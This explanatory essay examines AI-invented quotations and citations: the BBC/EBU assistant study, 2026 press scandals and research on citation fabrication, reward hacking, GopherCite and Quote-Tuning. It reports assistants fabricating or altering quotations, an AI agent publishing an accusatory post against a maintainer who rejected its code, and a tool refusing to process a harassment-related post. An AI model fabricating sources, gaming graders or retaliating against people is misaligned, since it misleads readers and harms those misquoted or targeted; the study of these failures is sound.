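Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to trip the assistants up. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to the sources than usual.

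The journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. For quotations, they checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. They could rate an answer's quotations as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say that they didn't know. A significant issue was one that materially affected the accuracy of the quotations. Staff at each broadcaster then reviewed every significant rating.

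The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names guards against bias towards one company, though not against a general dislike of AI summaries.

| Assistant | Answers with a direct quotation | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
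| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) | 134 (71%) | 5 (3%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) | 192 (62%) | 6 (2%) |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) | 158 (60%) | 11 (4%) |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) | 99 (34%) | 29 (10%) |
| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) | 583 (55%) | 51 (5%) |

The distinction between "some" and "significant" issues is close to the US Supreme Court's test in *Masson*, which counted a change of wording only if it materially changed the meaning. A magazine checker with a transcript would be stricter and would probably also object to many of the answers rated "some issues". Including those answers brings the share with a quotation problem to 40%. This figure is rougher than the 12% for significant issues, because the study doesn't describe the minor problems and the reviewers concentrated on the significant ones.

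In 87 of the 128 answers with significant quotation problems, a problem involved content cited from the journalists' own organization, so they could compare the quotation with what they had published. This was often difficult with Gemini, which gave no link to a specific page in 42% of all its answers. That may explain why the journalists so often chose "don't know" for its quotations.

### What the 12% is a share of

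Only 39% of the answers contained a direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant quotation problem. That is just under 5% of all 2,709 answers. The 12% figure is more useful to a reader looking at a quotation, and the 5% figure to someone who wants to know how often a news answer will contain a badly wrong one.

Neither figure gives the chance that a particular quotation is wrong. Suppose 100 answers contain three quotations each, and 12 of those answers have one bad quotation each. Then 12 of 300 quotations are bad, or 4%. Now suppose 88 answers contain one accurate quotation each, and the other 12 contain three bad ones each. Then 36 of 124 are bad, or 29%. Both sets would score 12% in the study, which did not publish the number of quotations.

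This also complicates comparisons between assistants. Copilot tended to write the shortest answers, and fewer of them quoted anybody. If its answers also contained fewer quotations each, it had fewer chances to get one wrong, and it appears more accurate partly because its answers were short.

Rates for individual broadcasters ranged from 2% to 25%. On average, each set of ratings included only about 46 answers with quotations, so the lowest rate could reflect one bad answer and the highest about a dozen. Some journalists may also have been stricter than others. The study's example questions are requests for facts and explanations, and none is about what somebody said. An assistant might do better or worse when asked for a quotation.

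### A bin strike, a trade war and a minerals deal

BBC/EBU don't divide the 12% into fabricated, altered and misattributed quotations, but they give examples of each. The first example comes from an extra question that the BBC added to the common set, so it isn't among the 1,053 answers.

The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The answer contained three false quotations, two of them under the heading "Key Quotes". One quoted the Unite union as calling the council's plans an "assault on wages and working conditions", and another quoted an unnamed council spokesperson on measures to support affected employees. The BBC could find neither of these plausible-sounding quotations in the cited articles or anywhere else.

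The third was an altered quotation. Sharon Graham, Unite's general secretary, had said that her members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", which might reach £8,000, "with no mitigation". Perplexity kept the figure but replaced nearly every phrase with a near-synonym, so that the members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of that size "without any compensation". The gist is the same, and a court applying *Masson* might well excuse the change, but the new wording drops Graham's "savage", and compensation is a narrower demand than mitigation.

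A program that searched the cited BBC pages for the three quotations would have rejected them all. It would then have needed to look for similar passages to find which quotations could be corrected. Graham's real words were on the page and could have replaced the false ones, but the other two quotations had to be removed.

A small change to a quotation can do more damage. Asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Perplexity quoted a statement that the membership criteria "remain unmet". The German broadcaster ZDF had correctly reported the European Parliament as saying that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity turned a refusal to negotiate into a judgment on Türkiye's progress, and didn't name the Parliament as the speaker.

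The error about Justin Trudeau probably began in the press. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described Donald Trump's measures as a "stupid trade war". He actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only that one word in quotation marks. Radio-Canada's journalist suspected that ChatGPT's version, which put "trade war" inside the marks too, came from those reports.

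Software could easily repeat this mistake. Programs that compare texts often remove punctuation first, so that a curly quotation mark or a stray comma doesn't cause a false alarm. Without punctuation, the outlets' wording and ChatGPT's are identical, and the program would report a verbatim match in several newspapers. A checker following OCCRP's rules would not accept the newspapers as proof and would look for a recording of Trudeau. To avoid the mistake, the software would at least have to track where each quotation in an article begins and ends.

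Radio-Canada had also asked its question in French, and Trudeau's remark was in English. Eighteen of the 22 broadcasters worked in languages other than English, often on questions about foreign politicians. A French article may contain its own translation of an English remark, so a verbatim match with the article shows only that the assistant copied the translation correctly.

In the third case, ChatGPT quoted the words correctly but attributed them to the wrong person. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, had called her country's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". Answering the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, ChatGPT attributed the words to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named Svyrydenko. A search for the quoted words would not reveal this error. A checker also has to compare the speaker in the answer with the speaker in the source.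 This takes some understanding of the article, because a newspaper may name a person once and write "she said" for the next five paragraphs.

AI assistants sometimes use a source's words without quotation marks. The American broadcaster NPR complained that Perplexity had mixed direct quotations and paraphrase without marking either.

### When the assistant already has the documents

The assistants in the broadcasters' study had to find their own sources, so bad searches could have caused some of the errors. Hagar and colleagues, whose test on the proposed TikTok ban produced several fabricated quotations, supplied the documents themselves. They tested the paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents and attaches citations. For each set of 10, 100 or 300 documents, they asked five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main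 arguments to a request for testimony with page numbers. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 documents, so it gave 10 answers and the others gave 15 each.

ChatGPT and Gemini each hallucinated at least once in 40% of their answers, and NotebookLM did in 13%. Overall, 30% of the 40 answers contained a hallucination. The researchers attribute NotebookLM's better result to its citations. That is plausible, but NotebookLM and Gemini differ by only four faulty answers (two against six), and one of the researchers did all the rating.

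The errors also clustered within answers. Gemini's faulty answers averaged four hallucinations each, NotebookLM's three and ChatGPT's 1.5. These figures include all kinds of hallucination, but if false quotations cluster similarly, the broadcasters' 12% figure could correspond to a fairly high error rate per quotation.

### Naming the author from memory

An assistant that finds no source for a quotation may still name a speaker from memory. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on this in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. They took quotations of 5 to 30 words from a large collection and asked each model to identify the author. On a set of 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people, GPT-5.1 scored at or near the top, with 26.7% correct. At least six models scored below 10%.

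GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name for about 60% of the quotations and no name for about 13%.

The test was hard because the models had no web search, nearly all of them ran without the step-by-step reasoning that improves many answers, and they had to reply in one sentence. The researchers also balanced the authors by race, sex and fame, with fame measured by the number of Google results for each name, so the set went beyond the best-known lines. The models did better with more famous authors. Even among authors of similar fame, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for white women, Black men or Black women, so people in those three groups are more likely to lose credit for their words.

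Accuracy became nearly perfect when Berman and colleagues put the quotation and its author's name into the prompt, along with four other pairs. This is much easier than finding a speaker in a news article, because each name sits next to its quotation. The models did worse when the researchers asked only for the background to a quotation. Even with the author's name in the prompt, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author about 4% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, about 21%. A program that checks attributions should therefore take the speaker's name from a source and test it explicitly, rather than rely on the model's memory.

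### No newer count of misquotations

AI companies have since replaced the models behind the broadcasters' figures. By October 2025, when the study came out, OpenAI had moved free users of ChatGPT from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. Results had shown signs of improvement even before that. The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, and between that test and the 2025 study, the share of its answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy issues, including problems with quotations, fell from 31% to 25%. Later models may well misquote less often, but none of the 2026 tests of news answers described below measures quotations separately.

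The most encouraging results come from an audit of six chatbots in February 2026. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that many of them correctly answered more than 90% of 2,100 questions about the day's news. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a chatbot can pick the right option without quoting anybody. The full paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), also reports that how often a chatbot cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

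Other tests used more open-ended questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that researchers at Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and that the chatbots mostly debunked them. Rejecting a false story is a different skill from reproducing a true sentence exactly, so we can learn little from that result about misquotation.

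The EBU was still citing its October 2025 study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news. The work involved may be one reason there is no newer count. The BBC/EBU study needed 271 journalists, and some reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

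## Ars Technica, Mediahuis and The Future of Truth: AI-invented quotations in print in 2026

The assistants in the broadcasters' study gave each misquotation to one person. When that person is a writer who trusts the answer, the false quotation can end up in a newspaper or a book. This happened several times in 2026, and three of the writers later explained how. Benj Edwards covered AI for the technology site Ars Technica, Peter Vandermeersch wrote about journalism for the European publisher Mediahuis, and Steven Rosenbaum had just published the book *The Future of Truth*. All three knew that language models invent things. Most of the evidence about what their tools did comes from their own accounts, and each had a reason to present the false quotations as an accident.

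### Ars Technica and the blog post

In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks online, proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected it. A post then appeared on the agent's website accusing him of "gatekeeping", and he described the episode on his blog.

On Friday, February 13, Edwards and Kyle Orland, Ars Technica's senior gaming editor, published an article about the dispute on the site. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that weren't there. In one, he supposedly wrote that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace".

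Edwards explained himself on Bluesky two days later, in a statement that Tobitt (2026) quotes much of in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such incidents for the trade publication Press Gazette. Edwards said he already had a draft and wanted to add material from Shambaugh's new post. He tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract relevant passages word for word and list them in his outline. The tool refused to process the post because it described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". He was in bed with a fever and didn't check the quotations in his notes against the blog before using them.

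Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he supposed that a chatbot had failed to open his blog, which blocks AI programs that collect text, and made up plausible quotations instead. The two explanations call for different remedies. A model that can't open a page should abstain, while a model that already has the full text needs something to make it copy exactly. Edwards's version is better evidence because he was there, and Shambaugh's experience partly supports it. Shambaugh writes in a follow-up post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, that safety filters often cut off the chatbots he asked to research his case. That makes the refusal believable, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT returned afterwards, or whether ChatGPT or Edwards put the quotation marks around it.

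The source was a public web page whose text Edwards had just copied, so he could have searched it for the first few words of each quotation in seconds. Emailing Shambaugh would also have worked, but he says Ars Technica never contacted him. In 2018, Borel and colleagues had listed the site among the outlets that share quotations with sources before publication. Having a second author, Orland, did not prevent the error, and Edwards said Orland had no part in it.

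Shambaugh noticed the false quotations himself, and Ars Technica took the article down the same Friday. On Sunday its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologized and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed Edwards by the end of the month. Shambaugh thought the apology showed accountability working properly, but he wanted the site to restore the text and say exactly what had been wrong with it. Some readers had already taken the retraction to mean that the story about the agent was false.

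Ars Technica already prohibited unlabelled AI-generated material. Edwards said that he had always respected the policy and that humans had written the text of the article. The policy covered writing, but his mistake came earlier, when he was collecting quotations. The site's new guidelines forbid reporters to use AI tools to "generate, extract, or summarise" anything they attribute to a named source, including paraphrases. This would have prevented the error, though it also rules out extraction tools that copy accurately. A narrower rule could let reporters use any tool to find a passage, provided they then copied the words from the original. The ban has the advantage that reporters don't have to remember this second step, which is easier to forget when they are ill, as Edwards was.

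### Fifteen of Vandermeersch's 53 articles

Vandermeersch had edited De Standaard in Brussels and NRC in Amsterdam before running the Irish arm of Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the company's fellow for "Journalism and Society" and started a newsletter about the threats to good journalism. Some editions also ran in the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph.

In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch says he used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's notebook tool to summarize reports, then wrote from the summaries. According to Tobitt, the reports included a special online issue of the Columbia Journalism Review and an interview with the top editor of The New York Times.

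Menno van den Bos, a journalist working for NRC, looked for the quotations in the publications that Vandermeersch had cited. NRC alleged that 15 of 53 articles (28%) contained fabricated quotations, dozens in total, according to *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026). Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements. Mediahuis owns NRC, so NRC was investigating its own former editor, who worked for its parent company.

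A failed search is much stronger evidence here than it would be for a remark by Dana Whitlock, the fictional roads commissioner, because Vandermeersch claimed to have taken his quotations from particular publications. If a publication doesn't contain the sentence he attributed to it, his citation is wrong, even if the person said something similar elsewhere. That possibility is hard to rule out for everyone he quoted. In December 2026, Press.pl's *Sztuczna, kusząca, niebezpieczna* still described several dozen of his quotations as impossible to verify.

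Vandermeersch attributed quotations from the CJR issue to eight people, none of whom appeared in it, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). A checker could have discovered this by searching the issue for their names, without comparing any wording. One of the eight was Emily Bell, the Columbia University professor who wrote the CJR article. Vandermeersch quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether she had said it, she replied that she hoped not, because "it makes me sound like an idiot", according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

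Even so, Bell spent some time looking for where she might have said it, a search Vandermeersch had skipped before misquoting her. Google's AI Overviews led her to a speech by someone else who quoted her on a different subject. People who often speak in public can't remember every sentence, so even an honest denial is more reliable after a search.

Vandermeersch wrote that he had "wrongly put words into people's mouths" and should have presented them as paraphrases. He added that some reflected his own interpretation. Bell replied that nobody could have paraphrased these statements, because they didn't exist. She also thought that blaming a chatbot offered little accountability, and wrote that Vandermeersch had made up the quotations.

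It isn't clear how far that last charge is literally true. The Irish Times asked whether the tools had returned invented direct speech or whether Vandermeersch had turned their summaries into it. In his statement, he complains that language models "produce irresistible quotes", which suggests that the quotation marks were already in the output, but his admission about interpretation suggests that he sometimes added them. If he did, the tool may have made no error, because even an accurate summary becomes a false quotation when a writer puts it in quotation marks. In *Masson*, the US Supreme Court refused to let writers present their own interpretations as quotations.

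Bell's objection holds either way, because Vandermeersch chose to publish the words under his own name without looking at the originals. Fintan O'Toole similarly argued that an AI-generated article is phoney even when it happens to be accurate, because the journalist doesn't really know whether it is true (*Once one of the most influential people in Irish media, he ignored*, The Irish Times, 2026).

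Vandermeersch's conduct after he found out is the best evidence for Bell's view. He realized late in 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, but he had still not corrected them when NRC's story appeared. He doesn't explain why he failed to warn the Irish editors who had run some of his pieces and had reported to him as chief executive only months earlier, and AI hallucination can't explain it either. Mediahuis suspended him in March 2026, and the Sunday Independent and Belfast Telegraph took the articles down. The company's guidelines already required direct quotations to represent the actual words spoken.

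### The Future of Truth and the "fixed" quotations

Rosenbaum's book, about how AI changes what people believe, came out in May 2026. Five days later Ben Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, phoned him to ask for the source of a quotation attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Within two days the newspaper published a front-page story about AI-invented quotations in the book.

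Rosenbaum (2026) gives his side in a Fortune magazine article, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, and says 26 quotations didn't hold up. That phrase could cover invented, altered and misattributed quotations, as well as any whose source he could no longer find. He had used AI to organize his research, summarize documents and refine his language, and had disclosed this in the book's acknowledgements.

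Rosenbaum blames some of the errors on the editing, during which he says the AI "fixed" quotations. One of the false quotations was attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Rosenbaum says the new edition quotes her correctly and that he confirmed the words with her by text message.

This fits the way language models write. When a writer asks a model to polish a paragraph, the model generates the whole paragraph again, including any quotations. Ordinary speech is often clumsy and is an obvious candidate for polishing. The quotation marks and the speaker's name stay in place, so nothing on the page shows that the quoted words have changed.

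The book had five rounds of editing, with over 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders questioned citations, and Rosenbaum says it was easy to catch clumsy errors such as dead links, false identification numbers for academic papers and quotations with no source. Some errors that read well survived. His editors seem to have relied on something like the "sniff test" that Borel and colleagues described. The number of tracked changes doesn't show how often anyone opened a source. More editing can also do harm, because each round may change a quotation that somebody has already checked. OCCRP's rules require any significant late change to go back to a checker.

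Checking all of the book's more than 400 citations might not have taken long. OCCRP's example of a good footnote marks the exact place in the source and takes 30 seconds to check. At that rate, 400 citations would take three hours and 20 minutes. Footnotes without page numbers or timecodes would take much longer, but the editing lasted 15 months. Book publishers seldom pay for this kind of check, as the case of Jonah Lehrer's *Imagine* showed.

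Rosenbaum's explanation works better for Swisher than for the anonymous researcher. A tool can alter a quotation during editing only if there was a real one, and Rosenbaum should be able to give Mullin the source of a real one. A quotation that never had a source must have entered the book in some other way, perhaps through an AI summary of a document. Saved drafts would help to distinguish the two cases, because they could show whether Swisher's real words appeared in an early version and were changed in a later one.

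His Fortune article contains a different kind of doubtful quotation. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The words may match the chat exactly, but a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of its developer's position, so checking only the wording could miss the problem.

Event organizers cancelled his appearances, and a podcast dropped an episode it had already recorded. Rosenbaum accepts that he should have caught the errors.

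### Paraphrase, summary and revision

The tools failed these three writers in different ways. Edwards wanted text extracted verbatim but got a paraphrase. Vandermeersch treated a summary as the source. Rosenbaum, if his account is right, put genuine quotations into an editing tool and got altered ones back. Tobitt describes related problems that two other newsrooms had in the spring of 2026.

The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as saying that "turncoats" should resign their seats that night and fight by-elections the next day. The words were an AI-generated summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. The newspaper corrected the article more than two weeks after publication. It now quotes the real speech, in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. Poilievre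 criticizes defectors in both versions, so a checker who looked only for the gist might have let the false one through, even though demanding that politicians resign is different from letting voters petition to remove them.

At the Danish newspaper Berlingske, a journalist used a tool to summarize expert quotations from one of the paper's earlier articles. The tool never received the article but produced made-up results anyway. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist.

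| Writer | What the tool had to work from | What appeared in print | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | The full blog post | A paraphrase in quotation marks | Searching the post |
| Vandermeersch | Reports and articles | Statements that weren't in them | Searching the reports and articles |
| Rosenbaum | Genuine quotations, by his account | Reworded quotations | The original source or an earlier draft |
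| New York Times reporter | Not stated | A summary in quotation marks | The speech |
| Berlingske journalist | Nothing, because the article was missing | Made-up expert quotations | The earlier article |

Comparing each quotation with the original would have exposed the error in every row, or shown that there was no original. A program needs the source to catch an extraction or summary error, but it can catch an error introduced during revision with only the draft from before the edit. To do that, it lists every quotation in the two versions and flags any that differ. This check is easy to run, but it would miss a quotation that was already false in the earlier draft.

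Berlingske's problem was simpler still. A program could have confirmed that there was a document to summarize before letting the model answer.

### What Press Gazette's tracker counts

By September 18, 2026, the Press Gazette tracker had 30 entries: 18 from 2026, ten from 2025 and two from 2023. Four of the 18, at Ars Technica, Mediahuis, The New York Times and Berlingske, involve false quotations that AI tools supplied to writers. The rest include fake authors, invented experts, opinion columns written with AI and a doctored photograph.

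The list shows that false quotations reach well-known publications several times a year, but not how often AI use leads to one. Working that out would require knowing how many articles writers used AI tools for, which nobody has counted. The entries also differ in size, from Vandermeersch's dozens of quotations to the single one falsely attributed to Poilievre.

A list of discovered cases also doesn't show how many went undiscovered. Shambaugh recognized the false quotations because the article was about him. Van den Bos compared one writer's work with its sources. The four cases on the list imply a total of about 40 if one in ten is discovered, or about 400 if one in a hundred is, and the tracker is consistent with either total. An invented remark attributed to a famous person in a national newspaper is probably more likely to be discovered than one attributed to a county official in a trade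 newsletter.

The tracker includes the Telegraph and the British local news outlet Bristol Live, which both left what looked like a chatbot's own remarks in their text. Any reader can spot that mistake, but a smooth false quotation contains no such clue, so the tracker probably overrepresents leftover chatbot remarks relative to false quotations.

The rise from 10 entries in 2025 to 18 in less than nine months of 2026 is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Writers may be using AI more, or readers and rival journalists may be looking harder for it. Tobitt also describes the tracker as a new page, and recent incidents are easier to collect than old ones.

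The tracker also omits some public cases, including Rosenbaum's book and a book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin that CJR says appeared to be full of invented facts and quotations. False quotations that an editor catches before publication rarely become public. The broadcasters' 12% figure doesn't show how many cases are missing, because it describes what AI assistants produce before any writer or editor can check it.

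## A citation experiment and Quote-Tuning: what training teaches a model about sources

Comparing a quotation with its source catches an error after a model has made it. Training could make such errors rarer, but ordinary post-training may instead encourage models to invent sources.

Naboulsi, whose experiments appeared in November 2026, tested that possibility with citations rather than quotations. Naboulsi registered the predictions, questions and method of analysis before testing any model, which made it harder to adjust them later to fit the results.

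### Nine hundred questions about papers and court cases

The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical papers. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 were about obscure works that only 2 to 49 others had cited, and 100 had no correct answer because the work didn't exist. Naboulsi searched databases to make sure that nothing had a title similar to those of the nonexistent works.

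Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure papers, where a real answer exists but an invented one is much easier to produce. If a model invents citations only because it lacks knowledge, it should instead respond to obscure papers, which it can rarely recall, much as it does to nonexistent ones.

The main test covered 12 open models, which were four versions of each of three models. The earliest version was the base model. The next had gone through training on example answers, and the one after that through training on pairs of better and worse answers. The last was the finished release. Each of the 12 answered every question under four prompts:

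- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation;
- the question with a request for a long answer and no mention of sources.

The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Naboulsi looked these up in databases and used an AI judge with web search to check any that the databases didn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, and an answer without citations counted as honest.

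Fabrication rose sharply with post-training. For obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones. Most of the increase came during training on example answers, and the rate barely differed between the last two stages.

The prediction failed. Fabrication rose for all three kinds of question, but not significantly more steeply for obscure works than for well-known ones. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi added three more models, which raised that chance to 83%, and still didn't find the effect. If anything, fabrication rose slightly more steeply for well-known works.

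### Asking for sources

The prompts produced the clearest result, because they changed a model's behaviour without changing the model.

| Models | Fabricated answers, question alone | Fabricated answers, citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. The base models seldom cited anything, so their low rates don't mean they were careful. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for its finished version. The Qwen2.5-72B base model, one of those Naboulsi added later, behaved like a post-trained model, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Across all 15 models, the difference shrinks to 41.5 points.

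Answer length doesn't explain the result, although longer answers have more room for invented citations. When the prompt asked post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources, about 45% of their answers contained a fabrication, 28 percentage points lower than when it asked for citations. Across the 12 models, adding the note about uncertainty reduced the share of answers containing any citation to 32%, from 68% for the question alone.

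The percentages are rough. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand and found that the automatic process had caught 78% of the invented ones, and that 78% of the citations it flagged were invented. No second person checked the labels. The database checks had also passed some invented works as real, and the 47.8-point difference includes a later correction for this. Without the correction, the difference is still 33.5 points.

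### What a careless grader would prefer

Naboulsi also built a simple stand-in for a grader who never checks whether a source exists. It scored answers on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and publication venues looked. The finished OLMo 2 model's answer scored higher than the base model's in 86% of 3,600 pairs. Nearly all of this difference came from the number of citations. Of the 904 pairs in which both answers had the same number, 856 tied.

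A reward system with this preference would favour models that cite more, whether or not the sources exist. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are an example is "possibly, but not proven". The study compared models from different stages of training and did not vary the reward. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so when a user asks for two citations, they supply two. That would also fit the broad rise in fabrication, because the models would follow instructions on every kind of question. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare them.

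In another experiment, a simple classifier read the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model during citations. Given one invented and one real citation, it identified the invented one about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than guessing on citations. A detector built for false facts may therefore miss invented sources, and it is unclear whether either kind would work on quotations.

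### How far citations can stand in for quotations

An invented citation, like an invented quotation, looks like evidence but sends the reader to something that isn't there. Models also alter real citations, which is much like altering a quotation. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that when models named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the authors right only 51.7% of the time. When they got them wrong, they usually kept the real first author and invented the rest.

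But models often quote without being asked to, whereas they mostly give citations on request. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. In the broadcasters' study, 39% of answers to ordinary news questions contained a direct quotation. A request for sources may trigger invented citations, but it can't fully explain invented quotations.

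Naser also found that every model fabricated more often when asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones, by 19 percentage points overall. Quotations probably follow the same pattern, since a model has had less chance to memorize last month's council meeting than a famous speech. When at least three models in Naser's experiment cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence that a quotation is real, because several models could easily produce the same famous misquotation, which they may all have learned from the same websites.

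Naboulsi's experiments also reveal little about whether the cited works support the claims. The AI judge had a category for real works that didn't, but never used it. The study covered only open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and some newer commercial models abstain far more often. In the biomedical study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of its responses, while 24 of the 26 models declined less than 3% of the time. Training can evidently produce a model that often declines, but Opus 4.8's remaining answers were still unreliable, with 21.3% of their references invented.

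### GopherCite

Researchers at DeepMind had already tried to train a model to show its evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answered a question and added a passage copied from a web page. The system sent the question to Google Search and gave the model the resulting pages. A restriction on decoding guaranteed that the passage was exact. Without the restriction, the model still copied perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of training on good examples.

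The harder task was choosing a passage that supported the answer. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible, whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true, and which of two answers was better. Menick and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments. They then used it in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it produces answers that earn a higher reward more often. They also used it to pick the best of several answers to a question.

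In two small tests, raters found the best versions' answers plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for explanations. Reinforcement learning helped less consistently than choosing among candidate answers. The best result on factual questions came from a version trained only on good examples, with the reward model picking one of 64 answers.

GopherCite also used the reward model to abstain, replying "I don't know" if an answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the success rates rose above 90% and 80%.

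GopherCite's reward model was given the quotation without the page around it, which is also what a user would see. It could not have penalized "The bridge is safe" for leaving out the warning to drivers that Dana Whitlock, the fictional roads commissioner, gave next. A supported claim could also be false. GopherCite did no better on a test built around popular misconceptions, because a real page can contain a false statement or describe a fictional world.

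### How Quote-Tuning works

GopherCite copied from pages it was given. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) tried to make models quote more of what they had memorized. Their method, Quote-Tuning, needs no human raters because a program scores the outputs.

The program divides an answer into every possible run of 25 consecutive characters and looks each one up in an index of Wikipedia text:

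score = runs found in Wikipedia ÷ all runs in the answer

An answer of 224 characters contains 200 such runs, so if 100 of them appear in Wikipedia, it scores 50%. The researchers had a model write several answers to each of 20,000 questions and used the scores to form pairs. The preferred answer had to score clearly higher than the rejected one and be similar in length. Without the length rule, training made the answers shorter. When several pairs qualified, the researchers kept the pair with the highest average score, so that even the rejected answer quoted a fair amount.

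They then applied a method called direct preference optimization. For each pair, it compares the model in training with a copy from before training started:

margin = log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)

Training adjusts the weights to increase this margin, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the preferred one. Training on the model's own answers, rather than on passages pasted from Wikipedia, helped keep the copied text relevant to the question.

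Quote-Tuning raised Llama 2 7B Chat's average score on new questions of the same type from 34.9% to 54.5%. Telling the original model to rely on Wikipedia brought it to 36.2%. Having the original model write 32 answers and keeping the one with the most overlap brought it to 50.4%, but required much more computation per question. The largest gain, from 25.7% to 59.2%, came when a base model continued Wikipedia passages.

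Some answers also became more accurate. When asked who had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in the NBA, the original model's answer was LeBron James with four, "followed closely" by Bill Russell with five. After Quote-Tuning, the model gave the correct answer, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with six, in a phrase that matches Wikipedia. On a test of truthfulness, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points each.

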